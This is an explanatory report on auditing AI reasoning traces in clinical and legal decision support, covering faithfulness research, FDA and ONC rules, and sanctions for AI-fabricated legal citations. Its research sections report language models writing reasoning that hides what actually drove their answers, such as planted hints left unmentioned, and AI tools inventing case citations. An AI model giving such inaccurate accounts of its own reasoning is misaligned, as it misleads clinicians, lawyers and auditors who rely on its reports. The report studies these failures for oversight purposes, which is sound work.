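# Explanation and audit requirements for AI reasoning in legal and clinical decision support

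## What a reasoning trace is and what an auditor can ask of it

Decision support software gives a professional information or a recommendation, but the professional makes the decision. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as alerting a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. Many newer ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to continue a piece of text. These systems can take a question in ordinary words and return an answer with reasons.

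In a typical clinical use, a physician asks whether a patient with atrial fibrillation should take an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood less likely to clot. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The system reads the patient's chart, calculates a stroke-risk score and recommends for or against the drug. In a typical legal use, a lawyer drafting a brief asks whether an earlier court decision supports her argument. The system retrieves the decision from a case database, replies that it supports her argument and provides a passage to quote.

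Both professionals can use the reasons to check the answer without redoing all the work, but the reasons can also mislead them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, point out that models built to reason at length produce well-structured text, which makes their errors look more credible. They name healthcare and law among the fields where this matters most. An auditor is anyone who examines the system's records afterwards, such as a hospital safety committee or a regulator. Auditors can be misled in the same way, and they often have only the records to work from.

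### Chain of thought, summaries and action logs

A reasoning trace is any record of how a system reached an answer. The term covers things that are quite different as evidence.

The best-known kind of reasoning trace is the chain of thought, the step-by-step text a language model writes before or with its answer. It began as a prompting technique. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question brought out intermediate steps and often a better answer. Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, developers have also trained models to write such text unprompted. The text may affect the answer because a model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything already written. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) adds an argument from complexity theory that a single pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation, so a problem that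 takes many steps requires somewhere to put the intermediate results. Still, a step that comes before the answer did not necessarily cause it.

A summary is a shorter account of the chain of thought that the model, or a second model, writes afterwards. Some products show users the summary instead of the full text. A summary can accurately condense the chain of thought and still be a poor guide to what produced the answer. An explanation that a model writes on request has even less connection to what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this point about an earlier design, in which a separate component learned from sample explanations how to explain a model's decisions. Such a component may write convincing explanations, but its training doesn't guarantee that they match the decision process.

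*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found ordinary addition alongside something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, but did not mention the lookup.

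An action log records the searches the system ran, the documents it opened, the calls it made to a calculator or a database, and the results. Usually the surrounding software writes this log, so the entries don't depend on the model's account. Nwadike and colleagues note that an evaluator can replay logged tool calls and compare them with what the model wrote. If the chain of thought refers to a kidney-function result and the log has no query for one, something is wrong. An auditor can use the log to confirm that the system opened a case, but not that the case affected the answer.

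### Complete, valid, faithful

For any of these records, an auditor can ask whether the record is complete, whether the steps are valid, and whether the trace is faithful. Each question requires its own kind of evidence.

A record is complete when it includes every source, required check and consideration that mattered to the answer. An auditor can test part of this by comparing the chain of thought with the action log and with a list of the steps the task requires. If a required step is missing, though, the auditor can't tell from the record alone whether the system skipped it or did it without recording it.

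A trace is valid when its steps are correct and support the conclusion, whether or not those steps produced it. Nwadike and colleagues require that each step be right under the rules of its field and that the steps be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. To check this, the auditor needs the chart, the scoring rule or the law report, but not the model.

A trace is faithful when its stated reasons are the ones the answer depended on. To test this, an evaluator has to run the system again with something changed (a counterfactual test) or removed (an ablation), because even an expert can't establish faithfulness by reading the trace. If the model relied on a step, altering that step in a way that should affect the solution should change the answer. If the answer stays the same through many such changes, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

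A fourth word, plausible, describes a trace that convinces a reader, whether or not it is valid or faithful. A busy professional notices plausibility first and can easily mistake it for validity or faithfulness.

A trace can have one of these properties without the other. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis because the case resembles examples in its training data, but then explains the diagnosis from textbook medicine, so the explanation is valid but unfaithful. Some researchers would still defend it as useful, since a doctor can check the textbook argument on its merits. Barez and colleagues reply that it invites too much trust and can hide a systematic error until an unusual patient arrives. A trace can also be faithful but invalid, as when a model applies a rule wrongly and writes down exactly what it did.

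Barez and colleagues put all of this under one heading, faithfulness. In their account, a faithful explanation must meet four conditions: its steps are relevant to the result, the conclusion depends on them, it discloses every critical cause, and its reasoning is sound. They say soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then list all four conditions as jointly necessary. That is a fair argument for keeping separate terms, because an auditor who reports only that a trace was "unfaithful" leaves open whether a step was wrong, was missing, or had no effect on the conclusion.

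Suppose the system answers the lawyer's question by citing a precedent in support of her argument and quoting a sentence from it. To judge completeness, an auditor looks in the log for a contrary decision that the search returned but the answer omitted. To judge validity, the auditor checks the law report to confirm that the quoted sentence appears there, comes from the court's holding rather than a dissent, and bears on the client's facts. To judge faithfulness, the auditor replaces the decision with a version that has the opposite holding and runs the question again. If the system still reports support for the argument, its conclusion didn't depend on the case it cited.

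### A right answer from wrong steps

An auditor can learn little about any of this from a correct final answer. The clinical question provides an example, adapted from one in *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing reasoning traces. The patient comes from that paper, but the errors below are invented.

CHA2DS2-VASc is a points score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation that Lip and colleagues developed in 2010. *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases on the accuracy of prognostic prediction models* reproduces the original table, which gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease, age 65 to 74 and female sex. The table gives two points each for age 75 or over and for an earlier stroke or similar clotting event.

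A 58-year-old man has hypertension and diabetes and none of the other conditions, so his correct score is 2. Suppose the model's trace gives one point for hypertension, leaves out diabetes, and adds one point for age, although 58 is below the lowest age band. The total is still 2, but the same steps would also give 2 for a 58-year-old man with hypertension alone, whose correct score is 1.

| | Hypertension and diabetes: correct | Hypertension and diabetes: flawed trace | Hypertension only: correct | Hypertension only: flawed trace |
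|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | omitted | 0 | omitted |
| Age 58 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The two mistakes cancel out for every 58-year-old with diabetes but give every 58-year-old without it one point too many. A hospital that tested the system on 58-year-olds from its diabetes clinic and checked only the final scores would measure perfect accuracy.

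The extra point from the flawed steps turns a matter for discussion into a recommendation. At a score of 1, a man is at intermediate risk, and guidelines advise the clinician to consider an anticoagulant, according to *Relationships, Current Issues, Safety and Efficacy of Oral Anticoagulation in Cancer Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*. *Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, a guideline digest from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), puts the threshold for recommending anticoagulation at 2 for men and 3 for women. These drugs carry a real risk of bleeding. *Anticoagulation Stewardship in the Era of Practice-Changing Evidence* (Aljabry and Alotaibi, 2026) puts major bleeding at 2 to 4 percent of patients a year in current cohorts on the newer anticoagulants.

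Practice now relies somewhat less on the score alone. The 2023 American guideline, as Aljabry and Alotaibi describe it, bases the decision on estimated yearly risk, recommending treatment at 2 percent or more and a shared decision between 1 and 2 percent. The 2024 European guideline replaced the score with a version called CHA2DS2-VA, described in *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines*. The points for hypertension, diabetes and age are the same, so neither man's total changes.

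Anyone with the correct scoring table can easily check the flawed trace for validity. But Huang and colleagues print the top age band as over 75, where the clinical rule is 75 or over. A patient who is exactly 75 then falls between their two bands and gets no points for age instead of two, and an auditor using their table would miss the error.

Whether the flawed trace is faithful is a separate question, and what a hospital should do depends on the answer. The model may have ignored diabetes and miscounted the age, as the trace shows, or diabetes may have influenced the answer and the written steps may be a wrong account of a sound result. Barez and colleagues describe the second kind of error in mathematics, where a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction. To tell the two apart, an evaluator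 can delete diabetes from the first man's chart, which makes it match the second man's, and run the system again several times. If the score stays at 2, this suggests that the model wasn't counting diabetes, and patients without diabetes are in danger. If the score falls to 1, the answer depended on a condition missing from the trace. The recommendation may then be sound, but nobody should use the trace to justify it.

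### Where the tests came from

The terms "faithful" and "plausible" are older than today's language models. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of "faithful" for explanations back to 1985, and they took the contrast with "plausible" from work published in 2017 and 2019. They objected that researchers kept confusing the two. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge gives it legal weight it doesn't deserve.

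Two of their rules for evaluators have lasted. The first is that human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, not its faithfulness, since people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. The second is that better decisions by users don't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided. They also thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable and wanted researchers to measure degrees of it.

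Turpin and colleagues (2023) examined the question for chain of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long superseded, often followed the pattern, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. When the bias favoured a wrong option, the models produced detailed arguments for it. Accuracy across a suite of tasks fell by as much as 36 percent.

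Chen and colleagues (2025) later ran similar tests with planted hints, one form of which was an explicit answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to this way of measuring. As Nwadike and colleagues summarize it, their argument is that such tests require the trace to state every influence and so mistake an omission for a lack of causal connection; a hint may even act through the written steps without being named in them. This is a good objection to calling such traces unfaithful, but for an auditor, a trace that omits a decisive influence is still incomplete.

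Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the model's reasoning instead of the question. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. In another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. The mistake changed the model's answer to a problem which stated that 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so that 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. When they changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model used the false figure and computed 6 percent. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67 percent instead of the correct 7.2.

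That didn't hold for every task. On algebra word problems, the model's final answers with and without a chain of thought differed more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, they differed less than 10 percent of the time. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the extra computing time alone helped, and found no gain in accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which counts against the idea that its wording contains hidden information useful to the model.

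On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its written steps when it can't do the task without them. If that carries over to clinical work, a model is most likely to write steps it doesn't rely on when the question is easy and routine, such as adding up a stroke score. But results for a single model ranged from under 10 to over 60 percent across tasks, so a figure from school science can't be applied to anticoagulation advice or case-law research. Researchers have since tested clinical and legal questions separately.

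## What United States rules require of clinical decision support

Two federal agencies in the United States have rules that bear on the reasons a clinical system gives, but neither requires the system to explain its answer about a particular patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a developer that wants its decision support to stay outside device regulation must let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification program for health-record software. Since January 2025 it has required developers to disclose certain facts about their predictive tools, but that requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

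### Staying outside device regulation

Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of the section's criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets them. FDA issued this guidance on January 6 and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. The guidance doesn't bind developers, who may satisfy the statute in some other way.

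Software that fails a criterion can still be sold legally, but it is a device, and FDA can require clearance or approval before the developer sells it. FDA's recommendations here about explaining the software's output are therefore conditions of an exemption, and a developer can give up the exemption instead of meeting them. The health secretary can also withdraw the exemption from a particular kind of software, after notice and comment, if the secretary finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

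Under the first criterion, the software must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system. FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, so software that reads five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor to diagnose atrial fibrillation is a device. Software that takes the diagnosis from the monitor's written report and ranks the treatment options can still qualify for the exemption.

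The second criterion requires the software to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or general, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. FDA expects general information to be independently verified, supported by evidence and free of material omissions. A language model may have trouble meeting this expectation, since nobody has verified all the text it was trained on. FDA doesn't discuss that case, but in one of its examples, a tool that drafts summaries of radiology findings stays under FDA oversight if it recommends a diagnosis using information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. A system that retrieves a named guideline and works from it is probably more likely to meet the criterion than one that relies only on its training.

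The third criterion is that the software supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional. Software that advises patients or their caregivers is a device. FDA also requires the software to inform the professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or unranked.

### When the software gives only one answer

Software that gives a single, specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the third criterion because FDA treats that output as a directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion.

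Several of FDA's examples resemble what a language model might do. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, and the clinician reviews, revises and finalizes it.

The anticoagulation assistant from the previous section is harder to classify. A single recommendation is defensible for a man with a stroke-risk score of 2, but a score of 1 leaves two appropriate options. The flawed trace in that section scored the man with hypertension alone as a 2 instead of a 1. A system that made this mistake would present one option when two were appropriate, and so fall outside FDA's allowance. FDA doesn't explain who decides that only one option is appropriate, or how the clinician would find out that the software had wrongly ruled out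 another.

### What the clinician must be able to review

The fourth criterion matters most for reasoning traces. The developer must intend the software to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient. To meet this criterion, FDA recommends that developers provide the following, in the software or its labelling:

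- The purpose of the product, the professionals it is for and the patients it is for.
- The medical information it needs as input, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
- A plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This includes the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, in enough detail for the clinician to judge whether they apply to her own patients.
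- With the output itself, the relevant facts about this patient and anything the clinician should know is uncertain, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

A developer can put the purpose, inputs and validation results in one manual for all patients, but the facts about the individual patient have to come with each recommendation.

FDA advises developers to identify their sources, such as by giving a guideline's date or version, and to explain them in plain language even if the software is complex or proprietary. Developers should put the information most relevant to the decision first, because too much detail can make the explanation less useful. FDA also thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example how it matched the patient's data to a guideline's criteria. Some developers may need to test with real users whether the presentation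 works.

In one of FDA's examples of software that passes, the software uses practice guidelines to list treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. The output describes how the patient's information matches the guidelines' criteria and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record.

One failing example is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labelling covers the purpose, users and patients, and the decision isn't urgent, but the software fails for three reasons. The clinician can't tell which information it takes from the record or the radiologist's report. She also can't tell whether the developer kept the validation data separate from the training data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity. Finally, she isn't told "the key variables that influenced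 the recommendations."

Another example that fails is software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The clinician knows which facts about the patient the software considered, but she can't get the full reports of the studies. The software also doesn't identify the studies that most closely matched her patient, or warnings from the drugs' labelling. FDA objects that she has no way to check the ranking against its evidence.

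### Urgent decisions

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion whatever explanation it displays, because FDA reasons that a clinician who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency connects this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no alert. FDA considers the bias stronger when time is short.

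FDA's 2022 guidance addressed urgency under the third criterion. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that moving urgency to the fourth criterion leaves the overall approach the same and that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

In FDA's examples, software that predicts future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts can qualify for enforcement discretion, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain can also qualify, but not if the pain is acute and follows an injury. FDA treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device.

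A clinician using software to choose a long-term anticoagulant in an outpatient clinic presumably has time to check a stroke-risk score. But FDA's list of devices includes software that uses a radiologist's score of a head scan to indicate whether a suspected stroke patient should start a specific drug. Even if both products used the same language model and wrote equally careful reasoning, only the anticoagulant software could qualify for the exemption.

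### Whether a chain of thought can be the basis

FDA doesn't address reasoning written by a model in the guidance, and says nothing about language models, chains of thought or explanations generated on request. It mentions artificial intelligence only once, when it includes "AI/ML techniques" in a list of general approaches that a developer might summarize for users. Covington lists the silence on AI among its main takeaways.

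A developer could still argue that a chain of thought meets the fourth criterion. It is in plain language, concerns the particular patient, and can show how the patient's data match guideline criteria, which FDA thinks will help a clinician. The developer could add that FDA allows alternative approaches. Comparing the anticoagulation assistant with each of FDA's recommendations shows that this argument only partly succeeds.

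| What FDA recommends providing | What a chain of thought could supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Nothing reliable | The labelling |
| Input information | The conditions the model mentioned | A list of the chart entries the software read |
| Development and validation | Nothing reliable | The developer's account of its data and studies |
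| Sources | The name of a guideline | The guideline itself, with its date or version |
| How the logic applied to this patient | The points given for each condition | The correct scoring table, to check them |
| Missing or unexpected data | A remark, if the model wrote one | An automatic check of the chart |

A chain of thought could contribute most to the row on how the logic applied to this patient. That row also raises the question, which FDA leaves open, of whether the "basis" of a recommendation means the evidence and rules that support it or whatever actually led the software to produce it.

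If it means the supporting evidence, a valid trace with checkable sources might be enough, even if the model reached its answer some other way. The clinician can look up the patient's age and conditions, add up the score and read the guideline. If she agrees, she has her own reasons and doesn't need to know what happened inside the model. This reading fits the statute's stated purpose, that the professional should not rely primarily on the software. It also fits the depression example, where the clinician mainly lacks the studies.

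If the basis means whatever produced the recommendation, the trace must also be faithful. The mammogram example supports this reading, because FDA faults the software for not disclosing the variables that influenced its output. A chain of thought can omit such variables and still look complete, as happened in Chen and colleagues' tests with planted hints. A clinician would have no sign that anything was missing, and usability testing wouldn't help much, since it measures whether clinicians can use an explanation. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, an explanation can improve people's decisions without reflecting how the system made its own.

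The first reading seems closer to the statute. Under it, a chain of thought can be part of the basis for a recommendation, but it can't replace the validation results, the list of inputs or the sources. A developer who presents it under a heading such as "why the system recommended this" is making a claim about what produced the answer. Supporting that claim requires counterfactual tests, and FDA doesn't recommend any.

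Length is also a practical problem, because a chain of thought can run to several pages and FDA wants developers to avoid information overload. A summary is easier to read, but it is one step further removed from what produced the answer.

FDA also makes no recommendation in this guidance about keeping a copy of what the clinician saw. A system could show a good explanation and have no record of it when a safety committee later asks to see it.

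### The 31 source attributes

ONC approached disclosure through its certification program. Certification is voluntary for developers, but providers must use certified technology to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments, as The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. According to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), 99 percent of hospitals and 91 percent of physicians reported having a certified record system in 2024.

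In a final rule of January 2024 known as HTI-1, ONC (2024) revised its certification criterion for "decision support interventions." Under the new version, developers had to make "source attributes" available to users, which are facts about a tool and where it came from. Many people call the result a model card. For predictive tools, such as a sepsis alert or a score for the risk of readmission, there were 31 of them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about health care AI, summarizes what they covered:

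- the tool's developer and source of funding
- its purpose and the patients it was meant for
- any risks and limitations the developer knew of
- the training data
- the validation method and the measured performance
- the plans for maintenance and monitoring

The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health information technology association, also lists out-of-scope uses and whether the tool used particular kinds of demographic or social data. Developers had to provide all this in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

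ONC wanted clinicians to use the new information. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged them to demand of their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

None of the attributes described the reasoning in an individual case. If the anticoagulation assistant had come with a full set, a physician treating the 58-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes would have read the same card as one treating the man with hypertension alone. She could have learned what data went into the tool and how accurate it had been, but not that it had left out his diabetes and added a point for age.

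The card could still have helped an auditor. In the example, the hospital missed the error because it tested the system only on patients from its diabetes clinic. If the developer had validated the tool on a similar group and described that group honestly, the auditor would have had a reason to try patients without diabetes. Source attributes are useful for raising this kind of suspicion, but the auditor would still have needed a trace from a particular case to find the faulty step.

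### Why ONC removed them

ONC proposed dropping the attributes in December 2025, as part of a plan to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports more than 6,400 public comments. The final HTI-5 rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026, as document 2026-21943, and most of its provisions take effect on December 28 or on January 1, 2027. It was much narrower than the proposal, removing 14 criteria and revising seven, but it still dropped the model card requirement.

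According to The National Law Review, ONC removed the requirements to support source attributes and to let users access and modify them. It also removed the duty to apply risk management to predictive tools and a related condition for keeping certification. It kept a user feedback requirement, but only for what it calls evidence-based interventions, not predictive ones.

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage. The health department estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will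 save $1.55 billion.

It is plausible that clinicians didn't read the cards, since a doctor on a night shift has little reason to study a tool's funding source. But The National Law Review attributes the evidence to developers, the companies that had to bear the cost. Some commenters also replied that the cards were mainly needed by hospital governance, procurement and safety teams rather than bedside clinicians. These teams could read a card before buying a tool and later compare the vendor's promises with its performance. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it.

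Hospital and clinician commenters also objected that removal shifts work onto hospitals, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), and the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion as it was. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter to the health department. The accompanying press release, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency*, adds that the Affordable Care Act bars providers from discriminating against patients, and that without the cards it becomes much harder for providers to know whether they are complying.

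ONC's argument about FDA is the weakest of its reasons, because much decision support meets the four criteria and so falls outside FDA's review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule alone is now the federal minimum for those tools. This is slightly overstated, because a developer that relies on the exemption is still supposed to let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation, and FDA's recommendations on data and validation overlap with many of the source attributes. But FDA's recommendations aren't binding, and it doesn't routinely check exempt products before they go on sale. ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in a later rule.

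### Who answers for an error

FDA's fourth criterion assumes that clinicians make their own decisions, and negligence law makes a similar assumption. Negligence is mostly governed by state law, and courts generally ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. The software's recommendation is not a sufficient defense. The developer may also be liable under its contract with the hospital or under product liability law, but liability is less settled for software than for physical products.

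Physicians' organizations have objected to physicians carrying all the risk. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm, and that developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability when those systems fail. The policy is less helpful to physicians who use decision support, because they formally make the final decision.

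Whether the physician can catch an error depends on its type. If the trace gives a 58-year-old man a point for age, she can catch the mistake with a scoring table, and a court might fairly expect her to, whatever the evidence on how often clinicians do. If the trace is valid but the recommendation depended on something the trace doesn't mention, she can't discover this by reading it. The developer can test for such an omission, and so can a hospital able to rerun the system with altered charts. Neither FDA's guidance nor the source attributes made anyone responsible for this testing.

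With the attributes gone, hospitals depend more on the contracts they negotiate. The Legal 500 advises providers to review their licence and service agreements. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and asking for them again at every model update. It also advises hospitals to monitor the tools themselves and to record which alerts clinicians overrode, which outputs they reversed and how long each review took. Hospitals could also add contract terms giving them access for counterfactual testing, which the attributes never covered.

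The federal nondiscrimination rule gives hospitals a legal reason to ask about a tool's inputs. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The CHA2DS2-VASc score uses age and sex, and the points for each are easy to find in a published table. But if a patient's sex affects a language model's output and the output doesn't mention it, the hospital will learn of this only from the developer or from its own tests.

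Some states have gone further and required a human decision by statute. In Texas, Senate Bill 1188 has applied since September 2025 to practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record. These practitioners must review all records created with AI according to the state medical board's standards and disclose their use of AI to patients. It is unclear whether a reasoning trace counts as one of those records.

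Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. State regulators may inspect the tool. The insurer must also give clinical reasons for a refusal, which explain the insurer's decision whether or not they match anything the software produced.

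Figures from a federal pilot suggest that clinician review can change many outcomes. Medicare is testing AI-assisted review of treatment requests in six states and pays the vendors partly out of savings from denials. In Texas, according to records that Nonalgorithmic cites, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and approvals rose to 84 percent after clinician review. So clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. This comparison required only a log of the software's outputs and the final decisions, but it doesn't show why the software didn't approve those requests, or whether its reasons were wrong, incomplete or irrelevant.

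## What courts and bar rules require of lawyers who use AI

Lawyers in the United States may use AI for research and drafting, but they are personally responsible for what they file in court. They have to check an AI tool's answer against the law itself. Their duties don't require the tool to explain its answer, or the lawyer to find out how the tool reached it. Courts have fined lawyers for failing to check AI answers, and in one case a judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client.

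### From competence to the signature

The usual starting point is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. The opinion is influential but not binding, because the ABA writes model rules of professional conduct and each state adopts its own version. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *California Ethics Panel Turns Up the Heat on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the opinion's subjects as competence, confidentiality, communication, candour, supervision and fees.

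Competence means having the knowledge and skill the work requires. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI needs a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, and must check its output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) presents more detailed guidance, which the board of California's State Bar approved in May. It tells lawyers to learn a system's data sources, limitations and common failure modes before using it, then review, verify and correct what it produces. The guidance also states that even the makers of these products lack clarity about how they work. A lawyer can therefore be competent without being able to explain why the tool gave a particular answer.

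Courts don't agree on whether a lawyer who fails to check AI output is incompetent. In 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia reprimanded a lawyer whose brief contained inaccurate AI-written summaries of agency decisions, including a summary of a decision that did not exist. According to Legal Newsline's *Pennsylvania lawyer dodges fine despite AI blunder*, the majority found that he had not violated his duty of competence. The third judge wanted a heavier penalty.

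The duty of candour forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a judge. The word "knowingly" limits this duty, because a lawyer who trusts an invented citation may not know it is false. Under California's guidance, a lawyer can't delegate candour to AI and must approve every document before it goes to the court.

Managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their colleagues and assistants follow the rules, which now includes having a policy on AI and training staff to use it. The California guidance extends this duty of supervision to "agentic" systems, which can carry out a series of tasks without a prompt for each one. The more freedom a system has, the more closely the lawyer must supervise it, and she may not let it file documents or communicate with the court by itself.

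Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure and similar state rules, whoever signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions are warranted by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A signer who skips that inquiry can violate these rules even without knowingly misstating the law.

In Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, a Pennsylvania case from April 2026, a lawyer filed a motion with erroneous citations, at least one of them invented. His excuses were that time was short, that his opponent had refused to confer with him, and that he didn't normally practise law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026), Judge Kai Scott replied that the question was whether he should have known the citations were wrong. She wrote that any first-semester law student knows to make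 sure that an authority supports the proposition it is cited for.

### Leiske v. Kidd

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery had to apply these duties to both a partner and his firm. The underlying dispute was about advancement, the payment of someone's legal costs before a case is over. Vice Chancellor Lori Will recounts the events in her July 1 order.

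On January 22, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief defending a magistrate's report in their clients' favour. Five days later, the defendants pointed out that the brief contained fabricated citations, quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lead counsel, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, admitted the next day that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text. He attributed the missed errors to a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief.

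The correction made matters worse because he removed the quotation marks from the fabricated quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The corrected brief still cited Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp. for the principle that fiduciaries' financial interests almost always align with those of the entities they serve. Perconti is a real decision, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle. When the defendants objected again, the partner complained that they should have conferred with him before telling the court. He insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

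On February 2, Will ruled for the plaintiffs on the underlying dispute but reserved the question of the AI errors. The plaintiffs' lawyers had defended the right result with a bad brief, and winning didn't excuse them. In an audit, this is called a process defect, which means that someone skipped a required check or took a prohibited step, whether or not the final answer was correct.

The court ruled on sanctions on November 13. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the partner chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had been piloting a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments, left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

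The court accepted that senior lawyers routinely rely on others for cite-checking. But a signer who knows that a draft contains AI text must ensure that someone has reviewed the authorities and that they support the propositions for which they are cited. The fact that the cases existed, or that the propositions were arguably consistent with general principles of law, did not excuse the failure. The court fined the partner $2,500, which he must pay himself. It weighed his early attempts to shift the blame against his later acceptance of responsibility and his long record before the court.

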